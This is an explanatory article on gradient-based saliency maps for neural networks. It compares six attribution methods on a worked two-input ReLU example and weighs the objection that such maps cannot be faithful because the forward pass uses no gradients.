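# Gradient-based saliency maps and the objection that networks do not use gradients when they predict

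## What a saliency map is and what it means for one to be faithful

A saliency map gives each feature of an input a score for how much it supposedly mattered to a neural network's prediction. For an image, the features are pixels, and researchers usually draw the scores as a heat map over the picture. Someone might start with such a map to find out whether a classifier labelled a photograph "dog" because of the dog or because of the sofa behind it.

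Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used a gradient to compute one of the first saliency maps for a deep image classifier. Their method is now often called Saliency. Guided Backprop, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and FullGrad came later, and all start from gradients but use them differently. The approach has also spread beyond image classifiers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses gradient attributions to trace how information flows through a language model, but warns that they can misjudge how strongly one component influences another.

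### The forward pass

A neural network turns an input into an output by sending numbers through layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. The network makes a prediction by running this computation, which is called the forward pass.

The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, called a logit, and a further step turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Simonyan and colleagues used logits because the probability of a class also rises when the scores of other classes fall, so a higher probability may have little to do with the class itself. They gave this reason when discussing a second technique in the same paper, which generates an image typical of a class.

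The simple function inside each unit is very often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It passes a positive sum on unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. One can therefore think of a ReLU unit as having a gate, a factor of 1 or 0 by which it multiplies the sum. Even after training, the gates depend on the input, so they can differ from one forward pass to the next.

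A network with two inputs and two hidden units is small enough to work through on paper:

f(x1, x2) = 2·ReLU(2·x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

Suppose x1 and x2 are two pixels and f is the logit of some class. At the input (2, 1), the first hidden unit receives 2·2 − 1 = 3 and the second receives 2 + 1 − 1 = 2. Both sums are positive, so both gates are 1 and the output is 2·3 − 2 = 4. At (1, 3), the first unit receives 2·1 − 3 = −1, so its gate is 0. Only the second unit, which receives 1 + 3 − 1 = 3, affects the output, which is −3.

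### The backward pass and two kinds of gradient

A derivative measures how fast an output changes when one quantity changes slightly and everything else stays fixed. A gradient is a list of derivatives, one for each quantity of interest. The standard way to compute a network's gradient is the backward pass, which starts at the output and works back to the input, multiplying local derivatives together using the chain rule of calculus.

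In the example, the backward pass starts with 1, the derivative of the output with respect to itself. The two hidden units enter the output with weights 2 and −1, so those are the output's derivatives with respect to the hidden units. A derivative passes back through a hidden unit only if that unit's gate was open in the forward pass, and both gates were open at (2, 1). The derivative with respect to x1 is therefore 2·2 + (−1)·1 = 3, and with respect to x2 it is 2·(−1) + (−1)·1 = −3, so the input gradient is (3, −3).

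We can check the calculus by changing each input slightly. Raising x1 from 2 to 2.01 lifts the output from 4 to 4.03, and raising x2 from 1 to 1.01 lowers it to 3.97. At (1, 3), where the first gate is closed, the same network has a different input gradient, (−1, −1).

| At the input (2, 1) | Value in the forward pass | Derivative in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 3 |
| x2 | 1 | −3 |
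| First hidden unit | 3 | 2 |
| Second hidden unit | 2 | −1 |
| Output | 4 | 1 |

The backward pass carries derivatives back through the layers. Despite its name, it does not run the forward pass in reverse to recover the values the network computed. In the table, it ends at (3, −3), not at the original input (2, 1). *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026), which deals with reconstructing a network's internal states, makes the same distinction between ordinary backpropagation and estimating the forward values.

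Most people who know of gradients in machine learning know them from training, where they serve a different purpose. Training compares the network's output with the correct answer, expresses the error as a single number called the loss, and computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. An optimiser then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. A saliency map uses the derivatives of a logit with respect to the input values, so it needs no correct answer and leaves the weights unchanged. In the example, the derivative of f with respect to the weight that multiplies the second hidden unit is 2, that unit's value. This is useful for altering the network, whereas the input gradient (3, −3) describes how f responds to changes in the input when the weights are fixed.

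Simonyan and colleagues argued from the linear case that a derivative can indicate importance. If a score is a weighted sum of pixels plus a constant, the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear formula approximates it close to any given image, and the input gradient supplies the weights of that formula. Around (2, 1), the formula for the example network is 3·x1 − 3·x2 + 1, which matches the network's output of 4 at that point.

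Gradients also take little compute. *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024) describes the obvious alternative, which is to cover a small square of the image in grey, record how the score changes, and repeat this at every location. This takes hundreds of runs for a single image. Changing one pixel at a time takes one forward pass per pixel plus one for the unchanged image, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), so a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels would need 10,001. The gradient takes one forward pass and one backward pass, but it measures only the effect of very small changes.

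### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two standards that researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. A faithful saliency map gives high scores to the features that produced the output, even if no sensible person would have used them. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, also hold that an explanation should describe how the model predicts even when the model relies on a spurious correlation.

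An old horse classifier shows how far the two standards can diverge. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) studied two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other a Fisher vector model, an older kind of image classifier. Both were accurate on horses, but about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag, and the Fisher vector model relied on it. The researchers drew heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a model's output back through the model using its own propagation rules. For the Fisher vector model, the heat concentrated on the lower left corner, where the tag was. Cutting out the tag considerably weakened that model's horse prediction but barely changed the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of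 a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's prediction from "car" to "horse".

Suppose someone had instead produced a map of a tagged photograph that highlighted the horse and rider and left the corner dark. It would have looked right, and it would have been a roughly true account of the neural network but a false account of the Fisher vector model, whose faithful map looked broken. Because the same map can be faithful to one model and unfaithful to another, we can't tell whether it is faithful just by looking at it.

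Real saliency methods have this problem too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that Guided Backprop's crisp outlines hardly changed when they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and has no access to any network, gave much the same pictures. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) suggests that this fooled people because gradient methods tend to emphasise edges, which also draw the human eye. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows two heat maps for one animal photograph, one as evidence for "Siberian husky" and one as evidence for "transverse flute". The two maps look essentially alike, but a reader who saw only the husky map would probably find it reassuring.

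For years, much of the field judged explanations by how they looked. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method, and a third of them offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few chosen examples. Measuring the quality of explanations has since become its own area of research. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 400 metrics for explanations from 362 publications and lists plausibility and faithfulness (which it calls fidelity) as separate goals.

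Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning. Their reason is that anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* describes a network that correctly labels a photograph of ramen "soup bowl". SmoothGrad highlights the eggs, the meat and the area around the chopsticks, while another method, Grad-CAM, highlights the eggs and the upper part of the bowl. The network might have relied on either set of regions. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a strange-looking map is also hard to interpret, because the fault may lie in the model or in the method that drew the map.

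Maps that help people make better decisions are not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, so the system would be useful even though its highlights were completely unfaithful. This can be dangerous in some settings. If a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it, that account may carry legal weight.

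They also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information and will differ from what the model did on some inputs. A single counterexample is therefore weak evidence against a method. A more useful question is how faithful the method is, and for which models and inputs.

### The objection and the ways to test it

The objection is that a gradient-based map cannot be a faithful explanation of a network's prediction. The network makes its prediction in a forward pass, which computes no gradients, so the map shows a quantity that played no part in the prediction.

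Mucsányi and colleagues come close to this when they say that the true causes of a prediction are the weights and the forward formula. But they draw the milder conclusion that no explanation much simpler than the network can be perfectly faithful. That would count against every kind of saliency map, not only gradient-based ones.

Jacovi and Goldberg note that a heat map amounts to a claim about which parts of the input mattered. There are three ways to test such a claim. One is to change the model, say by randomising its weights, and see whether the map changes too. Another is to delete the pixels that the map ranks highest and see what happens to the output. The third is to build a case whose answer is known beforehand, such as artificial images whose designer controls which parts can matter.

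Dembinsky and colleagues list 119 references for tests against a supposedly correct answer, 75 for tests that alter features in the order an explanation ranks them, and five for tests that randomise a model's weights. The first group should count for somewhat less as evidence about faithfulness, because it includes data sets in which people marked the regions that ought to matter. Jacovi and Goldberg reject such labels because agreement with them measures plausibility.

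## The six gradient-based methods and the numbers each one uses

All six methods run a backward pass, but they do not all use the same numbers. Some run the pass at inputs other than the one they explain, one changes the rules of the pass, and several multiply the result by another quantity before drawing the map. The objection is aimed at gradient-based maps as a group, but an argument that succeeds against one method may fail against another.

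At the input (2, 1), both ReLUs in the example network f(x1, x2) = 2·ReLU(2·x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) are active, the output is 4, and the input gradient is (3, −3).

### Derivatives at the actual input

Saliency uses the input gradient, usually in absolute value, so the score of feature i is |∂f/∂xi|. Simonyan and colleagues wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a class score. A colour pixel has three values, so they took the largest of its three absolute derivatives. They also interpreted a large derivative as marking a pixel that needs to change very little to affect the score a lot, and they expected such pixels to lie on the object.

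Simonyan and colleagues turned their maps into boxes around objects and entered a 2013 localisation contest. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, but the winner had trained on marked object locations and they had not. This is evidence that the maps often fall on objects, but not that they are faithful.

On the example network, Saliency gives (3, −3), or (3, 3) with absolute values. The absolute values rank the two pixels as equally important but don't show that brightening x2 lowers the score. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suggest that dropping the sign may still help, because a dark ball on a bright background would have a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background a positive one, although both are balls. The researchers got clearer pictures from absolute values on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The sign is more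 useful for handwritten digits that are always white.

Gradient × Input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, so the score is xi·∂f/∂xi. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) observed in *Not Just A Black Box* that this step considerably improved the look of saliency maps. The multiplication also changes what the score means. In a weighted sum, a weight times its input is the amount that input adds to the total. For a deep network, Shrikumar and colleagues describe the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero.

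The example gives (2·3, 1·(−3)) = (6, −3). Setting x2 to zero raises the output from 4 to 7, exactly the predicted change of 3. Setting x1 to zero lowers the output from 4 to 0, a drop of 4 rather than the predicted 6. The estimate for x1 is wrong because the first hidden unit's gate closes once x1 falls below 0.5, which the gradient at (2, 1) does not reflect.

If a network encodes black as 0, multiplying the gradient by the input gives every black pixel a score of 0. Smilkov and colleagues point out that the map could then never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the network recognised it correctly. They add that the maps may look sharper partly because edges in the image can appear in the product even where the gradient has none.

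### A modified backward pass

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced Guided Backprop in *Striving for Simplicity* to see which image patterns individual units in a classifier responded to, not to explain its predictions. Their image classifier had no max-pooling, the usual step that keeps only the largest value in each small area. An existing technique, the deconvolutional network or "deconvnet", did not produce sharp pictures for the classifier's higher layers.

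The methods differ in how they send a signal R back through a ReLU unit whose summed input in the forward pass was z. An ordinary backward pass sends R through if z > 0, a deconvnet if R > 0, and Guided Backprop only if both are positive. Otherwise, the unit passes back 0. Springenberg and colleagues blocked negative signals because these come from units that reduce the activation they wanted to visualize.

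At (2, 1), the signals arriving at the two hidden units are 2 and −1. Guided Backprop discards the −1, leaving only the first unit's contribution, 2·(2, −1) = (4, −2). The result can still contain negative values, such as the −2 for x2, because the rule applies only at ReLU units.

For the input (1, 3), the first unit's gate is closed and the second unit's signal is negative, so Guided Backprop gives a blank map, (0, 0). The output is −3, however, and the true gradient is (−1, −1). In their review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Wang, Zhang and colleagues call this failure to show negative influence a clear drawback.

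Springenberg and colleagues write that the method does not compute a true gradient but "an imputed version". In the example, (4, −2) is the gradient of a different network, the one left after deleting the second hidden unit. With more layers, which units the rule zeroes out depends on signals from the layers above. These signals vary from input to input, so the map is generally not the derivative of any one function. Wang and colleagues nevertheless group Guided Backprop with Saliency as a "vanilla" gradient method. The grouping fits the procedure, since both methods take one backward pass, but it leaves out a difference that matters to the objection, which is that Saliency, unlike Guided Backprop, reports a true property of the network's output.

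### Derivatives at other inputs

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced Integrated Gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to deal with saturation, where a feature has driven the output up to a plateau and the output's derivative with respect to that feature is zero. They required that if an input and a baseline differ in only one feature and the network's outputs for them differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. They also required that two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores, even if their internal workings differ.

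The method draws a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x, averages the gradient over all points on the line, and multiplies the average by the distance each feature has travelled:

IG_i = (xi − x′i) · ∫ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xi dα, with α running from 0 to 1

For images the baseline is often black, so the points on the line are dimmed copies of the photograph.

In the example, the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) consists of the points (2α, α). The first hidden unit receives 3α, so its gate is open along the whole line. The second receives 3α − 1, so its gate stays closed until α reaches 1/3. The gradient is therefore (4, −2) on the first third of the line and (3, −3) on the rest. Its average is (10/3, −8/3), and multiplying by the input gives (20/3, −8/3).

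These two scores add up to 12/3 = 4, which is the output at (2, 1) minus the output at the baseline, f(0, 0) = 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. It follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up a function's rate of change along a line gives the function's total change from one end of the line to the other.

In practice, a computer approximates the integral using a finite number of points, usually with between 20 and 300 gradient computations, according to Sundararajan and colleagues. The total is therefore approximate. In the example, ten evenly spaced points ending at the input give (6.6, −2.7), which sums to 3.9, and a hundred points give a sum of 3.99. Using a single point, at the input, gives Gradient × Input.

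The baseline also affects the result. Starting from (1, 1), where the output is 1, the same method gives (3, 0). The scores still add up to the change in output, which is now 3, but x2 scores 0 because it has the same value in the baseline and the input. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose score is close to zero, so that one can read the attributions as dividing up the output itself.

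They also argued that a short list of reasonable requirements singles out Integrated Gradients as the right method. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom, 2023) notes that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and gives four other sets of axioms. For each set, Integrated Gradients is the only method within a class of attribution methods that satisfies the axioms. Such a proof gives us a reason to use Integrated Gradients if we accept the axioms, but it does not establish that the scores describe how the network reached its output.

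SmoothGrad also averages gradients, but over noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ ∂f/∂x, evaluated at x + noise for each of n random draws

Smilkov and colleagues were trying to fix the speckled look of raw gradient maps. They suspected that derivatives fluctuate sharply with tiny changes in the input. They gradually added noise to an image, keeping it too faint for a person to see, and tracked the derivatives for one pixel. The derivatives changed markedly, even though the network classified every image correctly.

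Small noise does not change the result on the example network, because both gates stay open for any input near (2, 1) and every draw has the gradient (3, −3). If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, some draws close a gate and the average gradient becomes about (2.72, −2.74). The result therefore depends on the noise level, which the user chooses. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and saw little improvement beyond 50 draws.

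They had no correct maps to compare with, so they made these choices by eye, which tests whether a map looks plausible. They acknowledged that the scattered pixels that appear as speckles might really be central to the network's decision. In that case, smoothing would remove true information.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) show in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that SmoothGrad, with signs kept and enough draws, gives the exact gradient of a smoothed model. The smoothed model's output for x is the original network's average output over noisy copies of x. The result does not hold if one takes absolute values before averaging.

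Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad both need extra forward passes, the first on dimmed copies of the input and the second on noisy ones. The gates that are open in those passes can differ from those open in the original pass. In the example, the second gate is open for the input (2, 1) but closed along a third of the line that Integrated Gradients follows.

### Gradients for biases

FullGrad starts from biases, the constants that units add to their weighted sums. The input gradient assigns them no credit. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) came to biases through a conflict between two requirements, completeness and what they call weak dependence. Weak dependence requires the map to stay the same as long as the input stays in a region where one linear formula describes the network. Saliency meets this requirement, but Integrated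 Gradients does not.

They proved that no saliency map can meet both requirements in general. The reason is a matter of counting. The example network's linear formula around (2, 1), 3·x1 − 3·x2 + 1, has three numbers, and a map of two pixels has room for only two. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore gave the biases scores of their own:

f(x) = Σ xi·∂f/∂xi + Σ bj·∂f/∂bj

The first sum is Gradient × Input, and the second adds up each bias times the derivative of the output with respect to that bias. Training also takes derivatives with respect to parameters, but FullGrad differentiates the logit and does not update the parameters. In the example, the only bias is the −1 in the second hidden unit. That unit's gate is open and it enters the output with weight −1, so the derivative is −1 and the bias contributes (−1)·(−1) = +1. FullGrad's result is (6, −3) plus a bias term of +1, for a total of 4.

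The formula holds exactly for any ReLU network. Without biases, multiplying the input by any positive number multiplies the output by the same number. Any function with this property equals the sum of its inputs, each multiplied by the gradient with respect to that input. The proof extends to networks with biases by treating each bias as the weight of an extra input that is always 1.

Some quantities act as biases but aren't called biases, and these are known as implicit biases. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which shift and rescale values using running averages from training. Srinivas and Fleuret found that the implicit biases from these layers are often much larger than the explicit ones. In units with smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs, the part of the output that the local slope doesn't account for is another implicit bias.

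A list of bias terms is not yet a picture. In a convolutional network, a filter applies the same weights and the same bias at every position in the image. Multiplying that bias by the derivative of the logit with respect to the filter's sum at each position gives a grid of numbers, one for each place. FullGrad then processes every grid in the same way:

1. It takes absolute values.
2. It rescales the values linearly so that they lie between 0 and 1.
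3. It enlarges the grid to the size of the image, filling in values between the original points.

The Gradient × Input map goes through the same steps. The final picture is the sum of this map and the processed grids for every filter in every convolutional layer.

After this processing, the terms no longer add up to the logit. Taking absolute values turns the example's terms into 6, 3 and 1, which add up to 10 instead of 4. If rescaling then sets the smallest value in a grid to 0 and the largest to 1, as Wang and colleagues describe, the two pixel scores 6 and 3 become 1 and 0, and the pixel that lowered the logit by 3 disappears from the map. Rescaling can also make a filter with tiny bias terms count as much as one with large terms. Srinivas and Fleuret see this as an advantage because each filter's grid then helps show which places are important, independently of the other grids. The saliency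 map also leaves out the biases of fully connected layers, which have no position in the image.

Srinivas and Fleuret call the picture approximate for these reasons, and they openly explain how they chose the processing. Absolute values did well in their pixel-removal tests on photographs, but keeping the signs worked much better for turning a handwritten 8 into a 3 by erasing pixels. They advise users to pick the processing that suits the measure they care about most. That may be sensible engineering, but doing well on a test is weaker evidence of faithfulness when the method's designers adjusted the picture with that test in mind.

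### Which results add up to the output

| Method | x1 | x2 | Bias | Sum | Source of the derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency, with signs | 3 | −3 | none | 0 | The actual input |
| Gradient × Input | 6 | −3 | none | 3 | The actual input |
| Guided Backprop | 4 | −2 | none | 2 | A modified backward pass |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 20/3 | −8/3 | none | 4 | Points between the baseline and the input |
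| SmoothGrad, small noise | 3 | −3 | none | 0 | Noisy copies of the input |
| FullGrad, before it becomes an image | 6 | −3 | +1 | 4 | The actual input, for pixels and biases |

Only the Integrated Gradients and FullGrad values sum to 4. This isn't a flaw in Saliency or SmoothGrad, because their values are rates of change, which shouldn't be expected to add up to an output. Saliency's sum of 0 means that brightening both pixels by the same small amount doesn't change the logit. Guided Backprop's sum of 2 has no such meaning for this network.

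The Gradient × Input scores add up to the network's output except for an error exactly equal to the bias term. Without the −1 in the second hidden unit, the output at (2, 1) is 2·3 − 3 = 3, which equals the sum of the scores. Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline then also gives (6, −3), because no ReLU switches on or off along the line from the baseline to the input. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the two methods agree for every network whose output scales in proportion to its input in this way, so Integrated Gradients can be computed with one forward and one backward pass. Sarpong and Commey list Gradient × Input as complete only for linear models, but it is complete for any ReLU network without biases.

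Completeness does not determine how to divide the total. FullGrad keeps the bias's +1 separate, while Integrated Gradients must divide it between the pixels, so its scores exceed those of Gradient × Input by 2/3 for x1 and 1/3 for x2. Giving x1 all 4 points and x2 none would also be complete, but it would describe the network poorly. Sundararajan and colleagues describe completeness only as a check that the accounting is reasonably comprehensive.

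### When different methods give the same numbers

Some of these methods are closer to one another, and to methods outside the six, than their formulas suggest. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) compared Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients with DeepLIFT and ε-LRP, which pass scores back by rules of their own. DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) presented in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, compares each unit's activation with its activation for a reference input. ε-LRP is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation.

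Ancona and colleagues proved that a backward pass with one change can compute both. If h is the function inside a unit and z is the sum the unit receives, the ordinary backward pass multiplies by the slope of h at z. The version of DeepLIFT they studied instead multiplies by (h(z) − h(z̄))/(z − z̄), where z̄ is the sum the unit receives when the baseline is the input. This ratio is the unit's average slope between baseline and input. At the end, DeepLIFT multiplies the result by the input's difference from the baseline.

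In the example with a zero baseline, the second hidden unit goes from a sum of −1 and an output of 0 to a sum of 2 and an output of 2. Its average slope is 2/3, while the first unit's is 1. The result is (20/3, −8/3), the same as for Integrated Gradients. The two methods agree because, with one hidden layer, averaging each gate separately is the same as averaging the whole gradient. In deeper networks they generally differ, but Ancona and colleagues found DeepLIFT to be a good and faster approximation of Integrated Gradients in most of their experiments. The exceptions were networks that multiply activations together, where DeepLIFT can lose completeness.

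They proved a more general result about when the scores for a group of features add up to the change in output from setting that whole group to zero. If the model behaves linearly, this holds for every group under all the methods they studied, and the methods all give the same scores. Otherwise, none of the methods can satisfy it for groups of every size. In the example, Integrated Gradients gives x1 a score of 20/3, but setting x1 alone to zero lowers the output by only 4. A shallow network that classified film reviews behaved almost linearly, and the methods agreed almost perfectly on it.

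The equivalence between ε-LRP and Gradient × Input bears most directly on the objection. ε-LRP divides the output among the units of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed to the sum, then repeats the division layer by layer. Ancona and colleagues proved that it equals Gradient × Input when all the units are ReLUs, as Shrikumar and colleagues had also derived in 2016. A ReLU's ratio of output to input, h(z)/z, is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, the same as its slope. A sigmoid unit outputs 0.5 for a sum of 0, so its ratio can become enormous near zero and the equivalence fails.

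At (2, 1), the output of 4 is the sum of 6 from the first hidden unit and −2 from the second. The first unit's sum of 3 came from 4 for x1 and −1 for x2, so its 6 splits into 8 and −2. The second unit's sum of 2 came from 2 for x1, 1 for x2 and −1 for the bias, so its −2 splits into −2, −1 and +1. In total, x1 receives 6, x2 receives −3 and the bias receives +1. Sarpong and Commey restrict the equivalence to networks without biases, but it also holds for this network, which has one, as long as the bias receives its share. Gradient × Input and FullGrad give the same numbers, but this calculation uses only the weights and the values of the forward pass, without derivatives.

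## The argument that a network does not use gradients when it predicts

The objection to gradient-based maps has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A faithful explanation of a prediction must cite what produced the prediction.
2. Only the forward pass produced it.
3. The forward pass contains no gradients.
4. A map made from gradients is therefore not a faithful explanation.

No published author seems to state the whole argument, but several state parts of it. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, come close to the first premise when they define faithful explanations as those that "reflect the computation the model actually performed", but they use a backward pass to produce their own. Mucsányi and colleagues come close to the second when they name the weights and the forward formula as a prediction's true causes. Mundhenk, Chen and Friedland (2019), in *Efficient Saliency Maps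 for Explainable AI*, computed maps during the ordinary forward pass, though for speed and memory rather than because of this objection.

The strongest form of the argument starts from a point made by Mundhenk and colleagues, that some devices lack the memory for a backward pass. Suppose such a device runs a classifier and labels a photograph "dog". It would give the same label if it had enough memory to compute derivatives. So the ability to compute derivatives makes no difference to the label, and we can describe each step that led to it without mentioning them. On this view, a map of derivatives may resemble the real explanation but can't be part of it.

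The first premise is reasonable if it means that an explanation must describe the process accurately, which is what Jacovi and Goldberg mean by faithfulness. It is much less reasonable if it means that every number in the explanation must have occurred in the process. For example, an accountant can truthfully explain a company's loss by citing a profit margin that nobody at the company ever calculated.

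The second premise holds for a single prediction with fixed weights. Mucsányi and colleagues add that the training examples that shaped those weights can also be causes of the prediction. Training used gradients with respect to the weights, so it doesn't help defend a map of input gradients.

The third premise is the difficult one because it can mean several things. It may mean only that no backward pass runs during a prediction. It may mean that the numbers in a gradient have no role in the forward pass. Or it may mean that a gradient is the answer to a different question from the one the user asked.

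### No backward pass runs during a prediction

A network does not use gradients when it predicts, but this settles little about saliency maps, because we can get the same numbers as the gradient without a backward pass. In the example network, we can carry formulas forward instead of values. At (2, 1), both gates are open, so the first hidden unit passes on 2·x1 − x2 and the second passes on x1 + x2 − 1. The output is therefore 2·(2·x1 − x2) − (x1 + x2 − 1) = 3·x1 − 3·x2 + 1. The coefficients of the pixels are 3 and −3, the same as the input gradient, although we took no derivatives. A backward pass takes less computation to get these coefficients when a network has thousands of inputs and we want to explain one output.

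*Respect the model* (2024) contains a proof of the same kind for a map that is not a gradient. The method gives each unit a share in the units of the next layer, multiplies the shares along every path from a pixel to the class, and adds up the products. The calculation produces the same map whether it starts at the pixels or at the class.

If running an extra computation made an explanation unfaithful, that would rule out everything except a printout of the network's own values. It would rule out covering parts of an image in grey, which takes extra forward passes. It would even rule out the maps of Mundhenk and colleagues. At each location, their method uses a logarithm to compare the activations of a layer's filters with their mean, and the network never computes that statistic.

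Defenders of gradients can also reply that a derivative is a fact about a function whether or not anyone computes it, just as a hillside has a slope even if no one has measured it. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which applies gradients to text classifiers, calls them locally "faithful" by construction because they show how a small change to a token affects the loss. Mucsányi and colleagues agree that the gradient gives the true rates of change, but they warn against confusing this with the claim that gradients list the true causes of a prediction. The warning is fair, since the slope of a hillside doesn't explain why a spot on it is 400 metres above sea level.

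The reply therefore shows that a gradient describes a property of the network, but it does not establish whether the gradient describes how the network produced this output.

### Effective weights in a ReLU network

In a ReLU network, the gradient's numbers do have a role in the forward pass. Once an input has fixed the gates, every remaining step multiplies by a constant or adds one, so the whole network reduces to a weighted sum:

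f(x) = W(x)·x + b(x)

W(x) contains the effective weights, which are the weights that the network in effect applies to x, one for each input value. The term b(x) is the total that the biases add. Both depend on x because the gates do. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, prove that networks keep this form if they also contain convolutions, average pooling, batch normalisation with its running averages, or skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. According to *AttributionLab* (2023), the piecewise linearity of ReLUs inspired Simonyan and colleagues to treat the network as linear.

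At (2, 1), both gates are 1. The effective weights are 2·(2, −1) − (1, 1) = (3, −3), the bias term is +1, and

3·2 − 3·1 + 1 = 4

which is the network's output. At (1, 3), the first gate is 0, so the effective weights are (−1, −1) and the output is −1 − 3 + 1 = −3. In both cases, the effective weights equal the input gradient exactly.

The product rule of calculus explains why. We can write the function inside a unit as h(z) = g(z)·z, where z is the sum the unit receives and g is its gate. The derivative is then

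h′(z) = g(z) + z·g′(z)

The forward pass uses the first term, which is the gate, but not the second, which reflects how fast the gate changes. A ReLU's gate is constant at 0 or 1 except at z = 0, where it jumps. Away from that jump, the second term is zero and the derivative equals the gate.

A critic might correctly answer that the network never multiplies x1 by 3. It multiplies x1 by 2 and then by 2 again on the path through the first hidden unit, and by 1 and then by −1 on the path through the second. The effective weight is the sum over the two paths, 2·2 + 1·(−1) = 3. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) gives the general version, in which a logit is a sum over all paths from the input to the output, and each path contributes an input value times the weights and gates along it. The gradient therefore summarises multiplications that the forward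 pass performed.

However, effective weights describe only what the network did with the pixels once certain gates were open. They do not explain why those gates were open, and a pixel may matter mainly because it opens a gate. Groß and colleagues also note that although ReLU networks allow this rewriting, the resulting weights do not generally line up with patterns in the input, unlike those in the B-cos networks they study. A person can therefore learn very little from the weights even when they are exactly right.

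A map of effective weights also leaves out b(x). In *Towards Better Visual Explanations for Deep Image Classifiers*, Grabska-Barwińska, Rannen-Triki and colleagues (2021) split up the logit that VGG-16, an image classifier built from ReLUs, gave to a photograph of a gazelle. The logit was 23.7, of which the pixels accounted for 15.7 and the biases for the rest, about a third. The last convolutional layer's biases added 4.03 and those of one fully connected layer added 3.19, while those of the first twelve convolutional layers together added about 0.3. The paper concludes that biases contribute very little in this network, which is true of those twelve layers but not of this logit as a whole.

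### Where gradients and effective weights differ

Many networks use smooth gates, and the critic's argument is stronger for them. The SiLU unit computes z·σ(z), where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Its gate, σ(z), changes with z, so the term z·g′(z) is no longer always zero.

| Sum received, z | Output | Gate used in the forward pass | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 0.88 | 1.09 |
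| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −2 | −0.24 | 0.12 | −0.09 |

When a SiLU unit's weighted sum z is 2, the forward pass multiplies z by 0.88, but the backward pass multiplies the gradient by 1.09. The first factor is like an average tax rate, which applies to all of someone's income, and the second is like a marginal rate, which applies to the next pound. The two rates are equal under a flat tax, as the two factors are for a ReLU. At z = −2, the SiLU's two factors have opposite signs. The unit outputs 12% of z, but its output would fall if z increased slightly.

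Replacing the two ReLUs in the example network with SiLUs changes the output at (2, 1) to 3.95. The effective weights (2.93, −2.79) and a bias term of 0.88 reproduce this output. The input gradient is (3.26, −3.27). If we multiply it by the input and add the bias, −1, times the output's derivative with respect to that bias, we get 4.35, which is 0.40 more than the output.

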